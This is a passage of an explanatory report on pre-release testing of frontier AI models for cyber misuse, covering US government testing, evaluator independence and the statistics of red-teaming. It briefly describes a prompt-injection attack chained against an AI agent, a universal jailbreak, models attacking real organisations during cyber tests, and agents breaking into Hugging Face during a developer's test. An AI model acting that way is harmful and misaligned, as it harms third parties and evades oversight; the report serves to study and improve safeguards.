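Mistakes in a published model are therefore a good reason to gather more feedback before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing open-weight models in tiers, making them more open depending on their demonstrated safety and the risks in context. For Beam, that could have meant giving vetted defenders and penetration testers more than 11 days with the model before its public release. Reflection had a group of early users, but its safety chapter doesn't report what they found. A longer trial would have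 delayed the benefits to legitimate users and might have done little to slow attackers who already had GLM-5.3.

Reflection has since restricted access to at least one security tool. Dynamic Business' *Reflection AI launches autonomous penetration testing tool* reported on 25 November that the company had started a Trusted Access Program with Laser, which lets vetted security teams run penetration tests autonomously. Reflection can refuse an applicant for Laser, but it can't stop anyone from building a similar tool around Beam. Such a tool might perform better than Mirror did on Irregular's challenges, which is one reason to repeat the capability tests even though Beam hasn't changed.

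## United States government testing before release

Reflection relied on private companies to test Beam before its release, but the US government wants to examine the most capable models itself at that stage. Developers' main contact for this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its experts judged GPT-5.5 only slightly better than an earlier model, and they tested Anthropic's fix to Fable 5.

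### What CAISI's agreements provide

OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI can test these companies' models before and after release, including in classified facilities. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

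NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements". It does not mention a minimum testing period, a duty to fix the problems testers find or a power to hold back a release.

NIST also said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. It didn't list the models, say how many of the evaluations concerned cyber misuse, or name any change that a developer had made afterwards. The total is evidence that CAISI has experience, but not that its work has made any model safer.

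A more informative case came in 2025, when CAISI's specialists found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. They at first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a prompt injection in an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI's findings clearly led to the fix, but they came after release and concerned the safety of the agent's own users, not cyber misuse.

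Outsiders have since had less chance to learn of such cases. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out a new executive order.

### The order of 2 June

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for testing models before release. The order directs government agencies and places no duty on developers, and it states that nothing in its section on testing authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made the vetting compulsory, and a later one would have given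 the government 90 days with each model instead of 30.

Under the order, the 30-day review period comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", who may have it for weeks before the public does. Press accounts usually describe the 30 days as the period before release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a much shorter review would comply.

| Matter | Under the order | Not public |
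|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those with cyber abilities above a threshold, as judged by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | The tests and the threshold |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | The rules on confidentiality and security |
| First users | Developers and the government choose trusted partners together | The criteria, and whether foreign governments qualify |
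| Results | Agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | When agencies consider sharing appropriate |

The last row matters most for safeguards because the order doesn't require agencies to tell a developer about weaknesses they find, and a developer can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. The order also doesn't give CAISI a role by name. Its parent agency, NIST, is only one of the bodies that the lead agencies must consult.

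### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 13-day preview

The framework didn't exist yet when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 Sol. On 24 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. A source told Axios that the government had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

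OpenAI confirmed the request two days later in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It limited Sol and its two smaller sister models to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the partners were around 20 companies and that the government had approved them. OpenAI described the process to Fortune as sending names and receiving feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI could have admitted a customer that officials objected to.

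The government published no test results to justify its request. OpenAI's results partly support the comparison with Mythos. Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and used about a third as many output tokens. But it had not produced a complete exploit on its own in tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, and OpenAI rated it below Critical. The public evidence that Sol could break into well-protected software by itself was therefore weak.

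OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. It wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. It accepted the limit as the quickest way to a broad release. OpenAI also said it was releasing the model in phases because benchmarks can't capture every way people might use it. The company might therefore have staggered the release anyway, though probably not with a customer list that officials had reviewed.

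Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted the restriction after further tests by CAISI and meetings with OpenAI. The company had sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that OpenAI had scheduled the public launch for 9 July. The preview had lasted 13 days.

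OpenAI had planned to use that time to learn which legitimate requests its safeguards wrongly blocked, and outside red teamers were to continue their attacks, so the delay could have improved the safeguards. But neither OpenAI nor the government seems to have published what CAISI found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. The known effects of the government's request were a later launch and a restricted list of first customers.

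Controls on who could buy Sol did not prevent agents running on Sol and another model from breaking into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, two days after the planned launch date.

### How voluntary the process is

OpenAI called its restriction voluntary, but agreed to it two weeks after the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By the time Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had agreed to coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use, according to the law firm Steptoe. A company that refused a request like the one OpenAI received would have had reason to expect an order. But Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain its cooperation.

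Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, also saw an informal licensing system without consistent rules. The executive order supports their description in one respect, because it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that thought officials had treated it unfairly would have to rely on another law.

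Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that officials could use the choice of trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic had already sued to overturn the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. None of this shows that officials unfairly singled out either company over its model, but without published criteria, neither the companies nor the government can easily show whether officials did.

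### A framework that stayed unpublished

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which observers had expected to read. An official said the government need not broadcast something just because it is unclassified.

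The next day, officials went through the framework with companies in private meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access to the details. Semafor cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only US developers' top products and exempt cheaper AI software. If that is right, the vetting may not cover a model like Beam, which trails the leaders, and would not cover the Chinese open-weight models that attackers can already download.

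Keeping the framework secret also affects competition, because companies that have seen it can plan launches around it while others may not know whether to expect a review. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the text published.

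The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner also asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction might help explain why, according to September reports, OpenAI and Anthropic would not give their new models to the UK institute, but neither company is known to have cited the framework as a reason.

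The White House does not appear to have published the framework since. On 3 December it announced dates under a separate voluntary accord with six companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal team and hire its own external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. A board committee is to review compliance by 31 January 2027. These dates don't concern government testing.

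### The argument over secret testing

Government testers have no product to sell and, unlike Irregular and Scale, don't depend on developers for contracts. They may also know things that private testers can't. A security firm can establish that a model writes a working exploit, but an analyst who has seen intelligence on a hostile group might know whether the group could already write one itself, which would give a much better estimate of uplift. There is no public example of classified knowledge changing a model's safeguards, though any such change might have been kept secret.

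CAISI has few resources for this work. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. By then the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. OpenAI has called for more funding for the centre and for mandatory testing there before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies such as OpenAI. Such reviews would also give CAISI's stretched team more models to test.

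The centre's political independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, reportedly because of the order's framework, even though that framework had been complete since August. It still issues general guidance. In October, it published ten practices with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency for organisations that train or test AI agents. They include planning for agents to often find and exploit mistakes in their set-up, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

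Some secrecy is sensible because if the government published its test tasks, developers could train models on them, deliberately or not, and the scores would no longer be a reliable measure of what the models can do. Detailed results could also tell attackers which model to use and for what. But Semafor contrasts the framework with drug approval and car testing, where people don't have to trust a secret process. It also suggests that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, including offensive ones. If so, the framework could succeed at gathering intelligence without improving any model's safeguards.

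The NSA could have a reason to keep flaws found in testing secret, because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. If a model under review found a new flaw in a widely used router, the NSA's defenders would want the manufacturer to fix it, while its hackers might prefer that it stay unfixed. The order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of vulnerabilities, but it doesn't require agencies to send it the flaws they learn of while testing models. There is no public evidence that the agency has kept such a flaw for itself, but there probably wouldn't be any even if it had, because the tests and their results are secret.

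The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres don't depend on developers' money, and they already have secure facilities, so they could check the tests without making them public. However, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres. They could catch a badly designed test but would be less able to challenge the government's interest in offensive tools.

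The government could more easily publish the criteria for trusted partners, because a hospital or power company can learn how to qualify without seeing any test tasks. It could also report how many weaknesses it had passed on to developers and how many it had confirmed as fixed. The UK institute already publishes far more than that about the models it tests.

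## What pre-release testing by experts cannot show

Testers sometimes report finding nothing, as four private companies did when they looked for a serious jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra. How much such a result proves depends on how many different things the testers tried, which version they had, and whether they were free to report a failure.

### What 300 clean attempts prove

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get a working exploit from a model, and the safeguards hold every time. If the safeguards fail with the same probability p on each attempt, and no attempt affects another, the probability that they hold through n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. For 300 attempts, the bound is about 1%.

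Safeguards that block all 300 attempts in a test could still have a failure rate of 1%. Safeguards that failed that often would pass such a test about one time in 20. An attacker who made 500 attempts against them would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%.

Ruling out rare failures takes very large tests. Anthropic found that its models had attacked real organisations in about one in 23,500 cyber test runs. Testers would need roughly 70,000 runs without such an attack to rule out a rate that high.

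The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but an attacker learns from each refusal, so the fiftieth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Once an attempt works, the attacker can repeat it, as the UK testers did with their universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

Testers also adapt, which makes it harder to count their attempts as separate tests. If they try 300 variations on one idea and the same classifier stops them all, the developer may learn little more than it did from the first few. Two weeks of work by skilled people who kept changing their approach would be better evidence, but the formula can't turn it into a failure rate. A developer that reports that no attack succeeded should therefore say who attacked the model, for how long, with what kinds of approach and how many times.

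### Estimating what two teams missed

When two teams of testers find failures, a developer can compare their lists to estimate how many failures both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations the same way. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then check how many of the animals in a second catch are marked.

In another invented example, one team finds 12 failures, a second team working separately finds 10, and 4 failures are on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's failures. If it also found a third of all failures, there are 30 in total, which matches the usual formula (12 × 10 / 4). Together, the teams found 18 different failures (12 + 10 − 4), which leaves an estimated 12 that neither team found.

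This works only if a failure found by the first team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Two teams that use the same methods will tend to find the same failures, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If shared methods raised the overlap from 4 to 6, the estimate of total failures would fall to 20. Since the teams would already know of 16, the developer would think only 4 remained. A failure that neither team has the knowledge to find, such as one involving the settings of a power station's relays, wouldn't affect the estimate.

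The estimate can also be too high. If the developer asks one team to test phishing and the other to test exploits, their lists will hardly overlap, even if each team finds nearly everything in its own area. Small numbers also make the estimate imprecise. One more shared failure would lower the estimate in the example to 24, and one fewer would raise it to 40.

Two testing teams may well share methods. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators they hire. Many of these people move in the same professional and social circles and have similar ideas about which risks matter. An estimate based on two such teams is therefore best read as a minimum. Comparing their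 findings is still worthwhile because it takes little work once both teams have reported, but it can't help when neither team finds anything.

### Too little time, and sometimes the wrong version

The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They say that with three weeks or less, testers can use existing methods to find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests, build supporting software for the model or repeat a test that went wrong.

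A longer test has a drawback too, because the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime. The tested version may then differ too much from the one customers get. Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings from a very early version may be obsolete by the time the safeguards are in place.

Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and conditions tested, and that an updated model needs a new assessment. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that, as of December 2025, companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risk. Even a test arranged for a particular release can involve the wrong version, as when the UK institute received a misconfigured copy of GPT-5.5 and couldn't check OpenAI's repair.

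Testers may also miss abilities because they can't look inside the model. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access: they could send requests and read the answers. With grey-box access, testers can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or train it further on their own data. White-box access lets them examine and alter all its internal activity. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which testers who altered a model or its internal activity found harmful abilities that prompts alone had not revealed.

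Attackers can't normally do this to a hosted model, but they can to an open-weight one. They can also build better tools around a model, which can significantly improve its performance. A larger budget may help too, as it did with GPT-5.5. A pre-release capability test can therefore become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

### Who the testers are, and when they disagree

Testers' backgrounds limit what they look for. Majumdar and colleagues report that most red teaming is in English, and that most AI experts overlook insiders who misuse their legitimate access. They also cite research finding that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. A team of exploit specialists working in English might therefore test a model thoroughly on browser flaws without learning whether it would write convincing phishing messages in Portuguese.

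Judging the results is also getting harder. Ahmad and colleagues expected that, as models improved, people would need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer was. The amount of material can also be a problem. The researchers from METR and Redwood Research who examined the attack on Hugging Face had so many transcripts that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as writing that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

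Qualified people can also reach different conclusions. Irregular and the US government's experts differed over GPT-5.5 at least partly because they made different comparisons, but METR and Anthropic disagreed more directly in 2026. Anthropic argued in a risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR had seen some of Anthropic's unpublished material as well as the published argument. The dispute wasn't about cyber misuse, and Anthropic's conclusion could still be true even if its argument was weak. But if Anthropic had published only its own assessment, readers would not have known that a qualified reviewer was unconvinced.

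Kalkar and colleagues propose sending disputed findings to a separate panel of evaluators and keeping unresolved disagreements in the record. In cyber testing, a developer could at least publish each group's estimate of uplift and state what the group compared the model with.

### Who pays and who sets the scope

Many reviews that companies call external are only partly so. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies of early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and may have been able to block the publication of negative results.

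Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because the developer still decides whether to give it access. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Kalkar's co-authors and the head of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The developer can also influence a test without interfering in its results. For example, OpenAI chose the malicious requests for the UK institute's test of GPT-5.5. If the institute's jailbreak had failed on them, the test would not have shown whether it worked on requests that OpenAI had left out.

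Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separate fund administrator assign evaluators and pay them for completing stages of the work, whatever they conclude. Evaluators also couldn't sell advice or repairs to the companies they assess. This would remove much of the incentive to please a developer. Some of the people proposing this system work for organisations that might get business under it, so they have an interest in it too.

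A California law passed in September 2026 lets the state designate qualified evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework. Checking compliance is different from testing a model, and an auditor might confirm that a developer has met its obligations even if the framework commits it to very little.

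Developers' safety frameworks have been weak so far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could have improved considerably just by adopting one another's practices.

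Most of the frameworks scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and concentrated on categories they had already listed. If developers brief testers the same way, the testers may never look for unlisted kinds of misuse. Seven of the 12 also scored zero on internal audit, so those companies may have nobody whose job is to notice what the testers' instructions left out.

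These scores are for written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young industry. Either way, a promise to act "as appropriate" is too vague for outsiders to tell whether a developer has kept it.

### Who may publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication.

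Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose that it has made major redactions. Reuters saw a contract of a kind developers already use with some evaluators. It can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, so what they can publish depends heavily on what the developer considers confidential.

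Developers have good reasons to keep some things confidential. They worry that an evaluator working inside one company could take its methods to a rival. Charnock and colleagues add that someone with grey-box access might work out details of a model's design, and that a leaked weakness in a classifier could help attackers. Publishing a new jailbreak can also help attackers. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers have long given software makers time to do the same.

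None of this justifies hiding that a safeguard failed or whether anyone confirmed the repair. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the developer and an oversight body, and giving the public a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence for a conclusion, so a company could not get a favourable result by withholding information.

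Testers may also soften a report without being told to. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the METR and Redwood report on Hugging Face, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. According to Reuters, the researchers said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also said they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected their decisions about drafting and redaction. A right to publish wouldn't remove that worry as long as developers can choose whether to invite outsiders.

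On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements under which Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work with the company's internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may get access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff, depending on the evaluation. Apollo is to spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, still much longer than the week or less that testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow OpenAI to request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable.

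Sam Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI would choose which employees Apollo could speak to and could withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz, who welcomed the pilot and praised the choice of assessors, also thought the pilot fell short of Altman's promise. The pilot matters less for cyber misuse, because the assessors are mainly studying whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't, rather than whether a criminal could get past the cyber safeguards.

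People who test a public model uninvited have no such contract restricting what they publish, but they have less protection. In 2024, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and Midjourney for a legal and technical safe harbour, according to Mezha's *Провідні дослідники штучного інтелекту вважають, що OpenAI, Meta та інші великі компанії*, which cites The Washington Post. They feared that companies would ban their accounts or sue them for testing safety without permission. Cyber testers are especially exposed because their requests look just like an attacker's, which a developer's monitoring is supposed to catch.

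Evaluators were still asking for protection from retaliation in September 2026, in a letter that more than 200 researchers have signed.

### What would show that real misuse had fallen

Outside testing is meant to reduce attacks on real people, and test scores measure that only indirectly. For example, Anthropic's results for the classifier it added to Fable 5 are evidence that the classifier worked against the technique the Amazon researchers had reported. The results don't show how many criminals had been using the technique, or what those criminals did once it stopped working. Charnock and colleagues' work on access and Stelling and colleagues' scores for frameworks are about the conditions for good testing, so they can't show how much harm the testing prevented either.

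A developer could get better evidence by introducing a repair in stages. Suppose a tester reports a jailbreak and the developer changes a classifier to block it. The developer could turn on the new classifier for a randomly chosen half of its accounts, then have reviewers count confirmed cases of misuse in each half without knowing which half an account was in. Comparing the weeks before and after the change would be less reliable, because misuse might have risen or fallen anyway. The reviewers should also count the legitimate requests each version blocked.

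Such a trial would leave half the accounts with a known weakness, so running one would be irresponsible if the weakness were a serious jailbreak. It might be acceptable for a minor one, or during the few days of a rollout that was already planned to be gradual. The trial might also find too few cases of misuse to show whether the new classifier works better. If reviewers found 20 cases with the old classifier and 12 with the new one (again, invented figures), a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

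Counting banned accounts is easier but can mislead, because a developer that improves its monitoring may ban more people even while misuse is falling. A fall in misuse on one company's service also does not mean there are fewer attacks overall, since attackers may have moved to an open-weight model.

To find out, investigators would need evidence from the victims. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to continue after release and to draw on reports of incidents and real-world use. Incident responders could record signs that an attacker had used AI, and developers could look for matching activity in their logs. This would work best for hosted models, because with an open-weight model there may be no logs to compare, and a responder who finds an exploit on a victim's server may be unable to tell which model wrote it, or whether a person did.
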